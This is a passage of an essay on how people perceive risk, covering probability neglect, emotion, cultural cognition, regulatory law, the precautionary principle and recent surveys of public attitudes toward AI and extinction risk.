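Delay also harms people, because the old pesticide keeps causing cancer while scientists study its replacement. Peter Huber, an American critic of strict liability rules, argued that new technologies are on average safer than those they replace, so holding only the new ones to high standards can make people less safe. Someone worried about weak evidence should be as wary of a poorly tested old chemical as of a poorly tested new one, and should worry less about the new one as good studies accumulate. If she trusts the old chemical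 because her grandparents used it and still fears the new one after twenty years of reassuring results, her fear is probably just a dislike of new things.

### Can emotions help people judge risks?

The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions such as sympathy, indignation and fear can reveal moral features of a risk. She rejects the common view that emotion is only a quick and unreliable substitute for reasoning. A woman who hears that an employer hid from his workers that they were breathing poisonous fumes may feel indignant before she can explain what he did wrong, and her indignation may lead her to ask whether the workers had agreed to the risk. An engineer who felt nothing for the workers might calculate their risk correctly but never notice that they had been wronged.

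Roeser accepts that people need to examine their emotions, which can mislead them. Scientific evidence can correct a fear that depends on a false belief. One emotion can also correct another, as when sympathy for people in the next town makes a man ashamed of wanting to send them his town's waste. This is a better account of moral judgment than one that requires people to set their feelings aside before they think.

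But an emotion can respond to something real and still be out of proportion to it. People who feel outrage about nuclear waste are right that a company created the danger. In Peter Sandman's study, though, outrage affected how threatening people found a risk almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the risk did. A regulator who treated that figure as a moral weight would let nearly 4,000 people die from radon to prevent one death from nuclear waste. Hardly anyone who felt the outrage would approve. Outrage gives the regulator a reason to ask what the company did, but he needs some other way to decide how much that matters.

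### Telling a value from an error

One test of whether a reaction expresses a value is whether it persists once the person knows the probabilities and trade-offs. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, Margolis disputes the prevailing view that ordinary people have a richer sense of risk than experts. He thinks they often notice a danger without noticing the drawbacks of removing it. In 1993, New York delayed the start of the school year so that inspectors could check classrooms for asbestos. Parents had wanted the asbestos gone, but as the closures dragged on, many decided they would rather have their children back at school. Their first reaction was apparently not a settled judgment that removing the asbestos was worth the disruption.

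Owen knows the odds and is still afraid, so persistence alone isn't enough. A person's reaction should also change when the feature he gives as his reason changes. Suppose a man objects to a waste site near his town. The table lists five reasons he might give and, for each, a change that should weaken his objection if that is his real reason.

| His reason | What to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked the town | The residents learn about the risk and vote for the site |
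| The company won't answer for an accident | It accepts full liability and has the money to pay |
| The town gets nothing in return | The town receives most of the profits |
| The waste could cause a painful death | The death would be just as likely but painless |
| Scientists know too little | Many years of good studies confirm the estimate |

If he says he cares about consent but is just as opposed after the vote, consent wasn't his main reason. He may have several reasons, so an interviewer should also try changing more than one feature of the case at a time, and should vary the probability too. Someone who objects to the lack of consent might reasonably be almost as angry about a tiny imposed risk as about a larger one, because the insult is the same. But the amount he wants the government to spend on protecting him should fall as the danger falls. If it doesn't, he is neglecting probability,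 even if his complaint about consent is justified.

The interviewer can test whether a reaction is proportionate by asking about deaths directly. If the man thinks an imposed risk is worse than a chosen one, would he let two people die from chosen risks to prevent one death from an imposed risk? Would he let a hundred die? If he says yes to two and no to a hundred, his answers give a rough limit that a regulator can compare with what the government spends.

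Distrust can make the results hard to interpret. If the man doesn't believe the official estimate, he is still judging the risk by his own, higher figure, so his fear may persist for the same reason as Ruth's. The interviewer has to ask how likely he thinks the harm is and may need to find a source he trusts.

Passing the test doesn't make a value a good one, either. A man might object to a hostel for former prisoners even though he knows it adds almost nothing to the danger in his street, and he might drop his objection if the residents were people he liked. His reaction would pass the test, because it persists when he knows the facts and follows the feature he cares about, but the government would still have to decide whether to give his dislike of former prisoners any weight.

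## How should a government respond to fears that exceed the evidence?

Officials can't interview everyone who is afraid, and they often have to decide before the fear has passed. In the summer of 2001, a search of a news database found 940 references to shark attacks in one month. There was no reliable evidence that attacks were increasing. In 1996, sharks had killed or injured 18 people in the United States, while buckets and pails had killed or injured more than 10,000. People still demanded new rules, and officials eventually adopted some.

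Sunstein describes two ways to respond to such demands. A technocrat would ignore the public's fear and respond only to the actual danger. A populist would act because the public is worried. Sunstein thinks both positions are too simple. The populist position has a particular problem when people wrongly believe they are safe, since he thinks a government should still protect them from real risks.

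He himself advises governments to inform people first. He would also give more decisions to agencies that are partly protected from short-term alarm, and require them to compare costs with benefits. If information fails, he would let the government reduce even a baseless fear when it can do so cheaply, because fear is itself a harm.

### Telling people the odds

Sunstein acknowledges that nobody has definitive evidence on whether giving people information reduces their fear. At Love Canal, the local health department publicized studies that had found little sign of harm, but one mother of three sick children looked at the sheet of numbers, began to cry and asked whether she was going to die. Sunstein knows of no strategy that reliably calms people about an unlikely danger, and suggests that the best one may be to change the subject and let time pass. After the September 11 attacks, President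 Bush presented flying as a patriotic act rather than stressing how safe it was.

Changing the subject is a better response to Owen's fear than to Ruth's. Owen already knows the odds, and hearing them again may only remind him of the disaster. Ruth has the odds wrong, and an official who avoids the subject doesn't correct her mistake. She may also trust him less if she later learns that he withheld the figures.

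Frightening people is much easier than calming them. Governments use vivid pictures of illness to discourage smoking, and Sunstein defends this if the danger is serious and voters can punish officials who manipulate them. But voters can punish manipulation only if they notice it. Sunstein adds that companies use the same methods to sell dangerous products. He is less comfortable with state lotteries, which advertise sudden wealth to sell tickets that are worth almost nothing on average.

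Sunstein is also wary of laws that make companies or doctors disclose tiny risks. A patient who learns of a one-in-a-million side effect may worry about it without choosing any differently. Some people would still want to know, and think they have a right to. Sunstein leaves that question open, but says anyone who discloses such a risk should help people put it in context.

### Fear as a cost

A man who can't get rid of his fear of flying may sensibly stay at home, even if he knows the fear is irrational, because the flight would be miserable. Sunstein applies the same reasoning to governments. Fear is unpleasant, and it also makes people avoid useful things. The scare over mad cow disease, for example, caused several billion dollars in losses.

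He would not count every unpleasant feeling. People who like to discriminate by race lose something when the law stops them, and he would give that loss no weight. By the same reasoning, a government might count people's fear of a hostel for former prisoners but not their dislike of its residents, if anyone could separate the two.

In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed that regulators put a price on a day of fear, as they already do for a day with a headache or a cough. Analysts would set a standard price by asking people what they would pay to avoid one "fear-day", then multiply it by the number of fear-days they expect a regulation to prevent.

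Suppose traces of arsenic in a city's water cause 0.05 expected deaths a year, and a filter that removes the arsenic costs $2 million a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the deaths prevented are worth $500,000 a year, and a technocrat would reject the filter. But 20,000 residents each spend ten days a year worrying about their water. If avoiding a day of worry is worth $10, ending the worry would be worth $2 million a year. If the filter did that, its total benefits would be $2.5 million a year, and the city should buy it.

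The table compares this filter with some alternatives, in millions of dollars a year. All the numbers are invented.

| | Cost | Value of deaths prevented | Value of fear prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, ignoring fear | 2.0 | 0.5 | not counted | −1.5 |
| Filter that ends all the worry | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Filter that ends half the worry | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Leaflet that ends half the worry | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

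A leaflet that calmed half of these people would be better value than the filter, and would leave too little fear to justify buying the filter afterwards. But a leaflet that calmed only one person in ten would only cover its cost, and the filter would be the better choice. Whether informing people is enough therefore depends on how well information works, which Sunstein says is unknown.

### Problems with paying to calm people

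The filter in the example is worth buying only if preventing a day of fear is worth more than $7.50, and there is no agreed figure. Interviews may not provide a good one. The amounts people offered to pay to avoid arsenic hardly varied with the size of the risk, so the amounts they offer to avoid fear may not vary with the number of days. Someone asked what she would pay to stop worrying about arsenic may also include what she would pay to remove the arsenic itself. Adding her answer to the value of the deaths prevented would then count the danger twice. A standard price for any day of fear avoids some of these problems, but it values mild unease the same as terror.

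Sunstein wrote in 2002 that researchers had not yet seriously tackled the problem. Until they did, he thought officials might use the intensity of public concern as a rough guide, since a strong political movement suggests that the fear needs attention. But a movement may be strong because it has a good organizer, as Lois Gibbs was at Love Canal, and officials using this guide would give no weight to people who worry alone at home. Adler, who is more cautious about public opinion, thinks the fear behind it is one cost among many and that regulators should not let perceived risk decide what they do.

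Acting on a fear may also strengthen it. Sunstein mentions critics of mandatory labels on genetically modified food, who say the labels suggest a danger where there is none. Residents who see the city install an expensive filter may decide that the water must have been dangerous and begin to worry about the pipes. People often grow used to a harmless technology, and regulation could interrupt that. A government therefore has to predict what people will conclude from its action as well as what the action will cost.

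If regulators count fear, they also give people a reason to spread it. A company that sells filters could frighten another 20,000 residents and add $2 million a year to the apparent benefits of its filters. Sunstein doubts that people would become more fearful just to get more protection. He is probably right, but that doesn't rule out campaigners and companies frightening others, and Sunstein himself says that interest groups exploit people's emotions by stressing the worst case. Regulators could refuse to count fears that someone has deliberately stirred up, but the frightened residents would suffer just as much, and campaigners often stir up fears that turn out to be justified.

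Calm residents would also have to help pay for a filter that mainly benefits frightened ones. Sunstein accepts this, and speculates that people with less education, who tend to be poorer, are more prone to probability neglect, so the spending would tend to help the poor. But a poor family that isn't worried about the water would still pay for the filter.

### Giving decisions to experts

Elected politicians have strong incentives to respond to excessive fear. Sunstein therefore wants specialists to review proposed laws, and legislatures to leave more decisions to agencies that can judge whether a danger is real. His example is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, which checks the costs and benefits of regulations. Because it works for the president, it is better protected from panic in Congress than in the White House.

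Sunstein concedes that experts have biases too, and that a democratic society may overrule them if its values justify it. *Costs and Benefits* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his book *Laws of Fear*, also rejects the idea that regulators should simply maximize net benefits, because efficiency is "hardly the only goal of regulation". His plan therefore depends on being able to distinguish people's values from their mistakes.

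### Do fears express a view of society?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Sunstein misunderstands where people's fears come from. He reviewed *Laws of Fear* with Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They say Sunstein sees the public as an "irrational weigher", who tries to weigh dangers against benefits but does it badly. They see the public instead as a "cultural evaluator", who forms beliefs about danger that fit a view of the ideal society. If they are right, experts who dismiss a fear as irrational may also be dismissing the view of society behind it.

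Their theory builds on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who sorted people's worldviews along two scales. One runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves, to communitarians, who put the group's needs first. The other runs from people who favor a fixed social hierarchy to egalitarians. Egalitarians and communitarians readily believe that industry endangers the environment, because that belief justifies restraining businesses they think create inequality. Individualists dismiss warnings about this danger because they want markets left alone, and supporters of hierarchy dismiss them because the warnings seem to cast doubt on the competence of people in charge.

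Kahan and Braman, in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, give two main pieces of evidence that cultural outlook shapes what people believe about risks. First, people divide by race, sex, religion, region and ideology, even after researchers account for education. If they disagreed only because the science is hard to follow, their beliefs should be scattered at random or depend on education. Second, beliefs about unrelated subjects go together. Someone who thinks gun control fails to reduce violence is very likely to think that global warming is no serious threat and that abortion endangers women's health, although the facts about guns are no evidence about the climate. Slovic found that even among toxicologists, cultural outlook helped explain whether they trusted animal studies to show that a chemical causes cancer in people.

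Few people can check for themselves whether a chemical causes leukemia, so they rely on people they trust, who tend to share their values. People with different values can therefore disagree about a risk without anyone being dishonest. Kahan and Braman conclude that publishing more information will not end these disputes. They think officials need to present evidence in a way that lets people accept it without giving up their values. An individualist, for instance, might take climate change more seriously if he heard about it from someone who wanted to build nuclear power stations rather than tax fuel.

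Skill with numbers may not help much. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan's research group, traces one of its later experiments to the dispute with Sunstein. Participants saw a small table of figures about either the results of a skin cream or crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream figures more accurately. When the figures were about guns, they were more divided along political lines than people who were bad with numbers. Attempts to replicate the gun result have had mixed success.

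### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is a form of bounded rationality, meaning the limits on people's ability to process information. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments influence their judgments of fact, and both habits can lead to mistakes. In his view, a democracy should respect people's moral commitments but doesn't have to act on their factual mistakes.

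In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied that worldviews pervade experts' assessments too. They argued that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions as products of bounded rationality.

Sunstein has the stronger argument about facts. If a man believes that handgun bans increase crime because his friends believe it, crime figures can still be evidence against his belief, however much it means to him. If the same evidence convinces him when it comes with a policy he likes but not when it comes with one he dislikes, he isn't weighing it well. The cultural theory also explains why Americans disagree with each other better than it explains why so many of them worried about sharks, or why law students' offers hardly varied with the odds of cancer.

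Kahan and his colleagues are more persuasive about what happens when only experts decide. Suppose a woman opposes nuclear power mainly because she thinks it gives a few large companies too much power. If officials consider only deaths and financial costs, they will disregard that argument, so she has a reason to argue about radiation instead, and perhaps to convince herself that it is more dangerous than it is. If they asked her about ownership and control, she could state her real objection, and they might find an answer unrelated to safety.

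Kahan also saw a benefit in Sunstein's plan. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), he compared cost-benefit analysis to the argument that harsh punishments deter crime. Both let people debate a policy's effects instead of fighting over whose values the law should honor. The full review includes a similar argument that expert analysis might protect the law from divisive and illiberal politics. This works only if people accept the experts' figures as neutral, and by Kahan and Braman's own account, many will not.

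### How American courts have treated probability

American judges faced some of these problems before the term "probability neglect" existed. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a stricter workplace limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia, it argued that it had to show only that benzene causes cancer, not how likely the cancer was. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1980. The leading opinion, which lacked a majority, required the agency to show with numbers that the risk was "significant". It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would be too small to justify regulation, but that one in a thousand might well be enough.

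These examples are a factor of a million apart, and agencies had to decide how to treat the risks in between. According to Sunstein, OSHA later called a risk of 1.64 in 1,000 significant and said that 0.6 in 100,000 might be approaching a safe level. The EPA set its threshold anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in a million, depending on the program. All of these figures are risks to an individual, so they don't reflect how many people are exposed.

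Some laws require agencies to weigh costs against benefits, which they can't do without estimating probabilities. In 1991 an appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on asbestos products. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos shingles would have cost $23 million to $34 million and saved 0.32 lives, or about $72 million to $106 million per life.

Sunstein sees these cases as an early understanding of probability neglect, and thinks an agency that ignores probability may be breaking the law. But the judges may have been thinking more about costs or the limits of an agency's power. Courts have not always insisted on numbers. In 1999 an appeals court overturned the EPA's limits on ozone and fine particles, partly because the agency had not said how much harm would justify a limit. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2001, and the limits survived almost unchanged. If courts always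 required a number, agencies would find it easiest to regulate the dangers that scientists have studied most, which may not be the worst ones.

### The end of mandatory worst-case analysis

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe the likely environmental effects of their major projects. Until 1986, an agency that lacked important information also had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. After the Reagan administration removed this requirement, agencies had to consider unlikely disasters only if evidence, not just conjecture, suggested that they could happen.

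The change reached the Supreme Court in a dispute over a development in Okanogan County, Washington, that might have devastated a herd of mule deer. The Forest Service had refused to analyze the worst case, and in 1989 the Court upheld the new rule. Sunstein thinks both sides had acted rationally. Environmental groups knew that a vivid worst case would attract attention even if it was very unlikely. The government could reasonably fear that the public would overreact.

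But officials also use worst-case analyses. An official deciding whether to let supertankers into a wildlife estuary needs to know what a major spill would do, even if that description would frighten people who ignore its probability. The old rule required both the outcome and its probability. An agency that leaves out the outcome keeps the public from overreacting to an unlikely disaster, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the agency has underestimated a danger.

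### When nobody knows the odds

The case for worst-case analysis is much stronger under uncertainty, when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. In those conditions, Sunstein accepts maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose that banning a new chemical would cost $2 billion, and allowing it might do no harm or might kill 100,000 people. Maximin favors the ban, because losing $2 billion is better than losing 100,000 lives. At the same value of $10 million per death, the deaths would amount to a loss of $1 trillion, so the ban would be worth its cost if the chance of disaster were above one in 500. An official who can't put a number on the chance may still be confident that it is well above or well below one in 500, and he needs maximin only if he isn't.

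Maximin ignores how much safety costs. The rule would still favor the ban if it cost $900 billion, even though allowing the chemical might do no harm. Sunstein returned to the subject after the COVID-19 pandemic began. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he made a narrow exception, arguing that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is catastrophic.

The precautionary principle covers many more cases. It appears in at least fourteen international documents, and one strong version would block an activity until science shows it will do no harm. *Your Money or Your Life*, a New Republic review of a book critical of cost-benefit analysis, gives the standard account that Europe follows this principle while America compares costs and benefits.

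Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because both regulating and not regulating carry risks. A genetically modified crop might damage the environment, but a ban might deprive people of better food and the environment of other benefits. If regulators must prevent every possible harm, they can neither allow the crop nor ban it. Japan faced the same difficulty when it closed its reactors, since doing without nuclear power had its own dangers. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear guidance largely because people concentrate on one frightening risk and don't ask how likely it is.

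Defenders can reply that they mean something more limited, such as requiring people who introduce a new technology to show that it is safe. That gives regulators an instruction, but it also favors whatever people already use, and defenders have to explain why harm from the new thing is worse than harm from going without it. They have a good answer when a short study could settle the matter, as with the old pesticide and the new one. Sunstein allows that the principle could be revised to consider how likely and severe each harm is, but regulators applying that version would be doing something close to a cost-benefit analysis.

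Maximin has a similar difficulty, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any choice. A new crop might ruin the harvest, for example, but rejecting it might lead to a famine that only the new crop could have prevented. One way to limit this, drawn from the 1986 rule on environmental statements, is to consider only disasters that some evidence supports. That works less well for a technology so new that nobody has had much chance to look for evidence, as many people now say of artificial intelligence.

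## How do people perceive the risks of AI?

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to artificial intelligence, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, but only 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers vary what they tell people to see how the answers change. Artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person, was "almost absent from the empirical studies". Researchers therefore know far more about how people judge chatbots and medical software than about how people judge the kind of AI that some experts think could cause human extinction.

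### AI on the map of hazards

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, placed AI on a map like Slovic's. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, first on how risky each one was and then on nine characteristics. The researchers averaged the nine ratings into two scores. Dread risk combined how uncontrollable, terrifying, fatal and involuntary the hazard seemed and how many people seemed exposed to it. Unknown risk combined how new the hazard seemed, how slowly it seemed to do harm, and how little workers and experts seemed to know about it.

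| | Riskiness | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and PINs | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware (harmful software) | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing (fraudulent emails) | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

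Carbone and colleagues describe AI as high on both dimensions, but its scores of 4.39 and 4.50 are not far above the scale's midpoint of 4. AI stood out only on unknown risk, and its dread score ranked fourth of the seven. The researchers also sorted the workers into four groups by how similar their answers were. All four groups gave AI their highest unknown-risk score, including the group that claimed the most expertise in cybersecurity.

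The workers rated AI as less risky than everything else on the list except browsing, partly because of what the other items were. Malware, phishing and theft are harmful by definition, whereas AI and browsing are useful but can go wrong. If people subtract benefits when they rate risk, as Gregory and Mendelsohn think, they will rate a useful tool as less risky than a crime.

Workers who gave AI a higher dread score also tended to call it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven hazards, while unknown risk had almost no relation to riskiness (−0.05). Slovic and colleagues found a typical correlation of only 0.19 between dread and perceived risk among individuals. But they measured dread with a single question, while the AI score averages five ratings and so contains less random error. AI may therefore not differ from older hazards in this respect.

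When students rated imaginary accidents, unknown risk was the better predictor of how strongly they would see an accident as a warning of worse to come. If AI follows the same pattern, one death from it could alarm people more than many deaths from something familiar. Internet searches provide some evidence of this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers prominently covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low, even though hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues think parents reacted to the suicides because they could imagine losing a child in the same way. Parents could have felt that without concluding anything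 about the future of AI, so the searches don't prove that people took the deaths as a warning.

The Italian results are weak evidence of how people perceive catastrophic risks from AI, because the questionnaire defined AI as tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or video. A worker who thinks of a chatbot writing emails has no reason to rate it as fatal, but might give very different ratings to a future system that nobody could switch off.

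### Present harms and imagined catastrophes

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of an AI catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. According to the University of Zurich's 2025 announcement of the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but did not make them less alert to present problems. Biased decisions and job losses still worried them much more than catastrophe did.

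Complete probability neglect would have produced a different result. People who considered only how bad each outcome was would have worried most about extinction, which is far worse than a biased hiring decision. But the result doesn't show that people gave catastrophe the right weight. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million would worry more about their job, and so would someone who treats a 5% chance as zero. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask what probability each had in mind. The answers would also show whether the warnings had raised people's estimates or had only made a catastrophe easier to picture.

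Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation of AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, was the weakest theme in every demographic group. To explain this, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely, as the public said in surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. A message can also frighten people without mobilizing them, since they may see nothing they can do about AI.

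Their third suggestion might explain why AI doesn't frighten people the way nuclear weapons do. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it could do so because viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. There are no photographs of an AI catastrophe. Films such as *The Matrix* depict one, but they may make the danger seem like fantasy.

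People also notice some failures of AI much more readily than others. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, such as helping with a quiz or suggesting recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants widely understood that a chatbot can invent facts, which a user can see on the screen. They were often unaware of failures that begin before a product reaches users, such as developers collecting data in harmful ways. So the public can regard AI as poorly understood and still overlook dangers that are hard to see. People who learn about AI mainly by using it may be slow to worry about these earlier failures.

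Not every survey finds that people worry more about present harms. In an early 2024 survey of 1,141 Australians, people were most concerned about AI acting against human values or causing critical infrastructure to fail, about criminals and terrorists misusing it, and about losing jobs. They were least concerned about bias and surveillance. Job losses rank high in both this survey and Hoes and Gilardi's study, but bias ranks high only in the latter, so the comparison between present and future harms depends a great deal on which harms a questionnaire includes.

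### How many people expect a catastrophe?

In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan published *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, a report on a text-message survey of 3,543 Australian adults. One in four believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years, up from one in five in 2023. The share who thought AI creates more problems than it solves rose by eight percentage points over the same period, to 65%.

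"Presents a risk" is a vague phrase. People could reasonably agree that AI presents a risk whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or at 90%. In the 2024 survey, about one in three Australians thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. That sounds like a stronger claim, yet more people accepted it. The longer period may explain part of the difference, and the wording may explain the rest. Neither poll reflects anything that has happened in AI during 2026.

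Most people will also acknowledge that AI is a danger when a pollster asks, but that doesn't mean it is on their minds. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

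### Before and after a talk at Harvard

People can change their estimates quickly when they hear the case for worrying. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience also asked questions.

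Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump exaggerates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each, so the smallest possible rise in the median from 50% was to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 to a lower one, and 54 did not move. The table divides them by how much they had already heard about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

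| Familiarity | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their numbers most. This is what we would expect if the arguments were new to them, but also if they simply trusted a confident speaker or felt that others in the room expected higher numbers. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

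The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and only about half of the 180 attendees answered both surveys. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience's answers therefore don't show what most people believe.

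Nearly all respondents called AI a global priority, though 43% of them put the chance of catastrophe below 40%. A 5% chance of extinction would be reason enough to make something a global priority, so someone who carefully multiplied probability by harm would agree at 5% and at 95%. The answers to this question therefore can't show whether respondents neglected probability.

### Do the same people worry about everything?

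Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analyzed answers from 5,255 American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. They applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, to nine measures of how people perceive the risks of AI. The largest group was "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%), followed by "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%). The researchers chose these labels, and people in the "Extreme Alarm" group do not necessarily expect extinction.

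The groups that were more concerned about AI also thought dangerous driving was a worse problem where they lived. Rafe and colleagues see this as evidence for the theory of Douglas and Wildavsky, in which people's fears express their worldviews. But that theory predicts people will fear some dangers and dismiss others, depending on what kind of society they want. It doesn't obviously predict that the same people will worry more about both AI and dangerous driving. Some people may be more anxious than others, or more inclined to choose the highest rating in a survey.

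The correlation between dread and riskiness among the Italian workers might also arise partly because some workers tend to give high ratings on every scale. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same tendency should have made ratings of unknown risk rise with riskiness too, and they did not.

Political differences over AI don't follow the familiar pattern either. Kahan and Braman found that people who want markets left alone tend to dismiss warnings about industry. Yet Rafe and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which American conservatives were more concerned about AI than other people, as were women, older people and those with less education. The cultural theory could explain this, since conservatives who value the existing social order may see AI as a threat to it. But the theory could also explain the opposite result, so it is hard to test on AI.

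### How safe do people want AI to be?

Surveys of worry don't measure how much danger people would tolerate in exchange for something they want. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey that asked 933 Australians about this trade-off. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who supports mandatory safety tests for advanced AI, reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of dying in commercial aviation at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year.

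Noetel says that, by expert assessments, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than that, and compares it to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. Four thousand times 150 deaths is 600,000 expected deaths a year, or about 330 people in each of the five planes. But the forecasts behind this figure give a 2% to 12% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, so there will most likely be no such catastrophe, whereas five crashes a day would kill people every day. Noetel has in effect described Hazard B as if it were Hazard A. An official who wants only to minimize expected deaths can accept the comparison, provided the forecasts are right. For everyone else, it replaces a small chance of an unfamiliar disaster with a familiar one that people dread.

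The 94% figure also comes from a question about safety that didn't mention any trade-offs. Few people would tell an interviewer that they want AI to be more dangerous than flying, just as few parents in New York wanted asbestos left in classrooms until they saw what removing it involved.

Other questions in the survey did include a trade-off. Four out of five Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A smaller majority would support a fifty-year delay, so people did take the length of the delay into account.

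People can support the ten-year delay without any special dread of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points prevents 360 million expected deaths, or 36 million for each year of delay. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Measured in deaths alone, the delay would be a mistake only if advanced AI could have prevented more than half of those 60 million deaths. If a catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, the delay prevents 3.6 million expected deaths a year, and whether it saves lives overall depends much more on what AI could do for medicine.

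Half of the Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by twenty years, which is harder to explain by counting deaths. A woman who expects to live another forty years would, if she accepted, have a 99% chance of living sixty more. That averages 59.4 years even if a catastrophe would kill everyone at once. If she cared only about her own lifespan, she should accept any risk below one in three.

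People who refused may have done so for different reasons. Some may have ignored how small 1% is. Mira would have a good reason to refuse, because she would be risking every future generation to give the present one a longer life. Others may think nobody has the right to gamble with the lives of billions who haven't agreed to it, or may not believe that AI would deliver the benefits.

In the same survey, only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to make AI safe. When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% mentioned privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it. Forced to choose, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. These answers resemble people's complaints about control and accountability in nuclear power, and a lower estimate of the danger would not necessarily resolve these concerns.

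People may fear weak regulation partly because they don't know what the government is doing. In a survey of 2,010 Australians for Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. People who learned about both might feel reassured, or they might conclude that the government is doing too little.

### Does AI fit the dread pattern?

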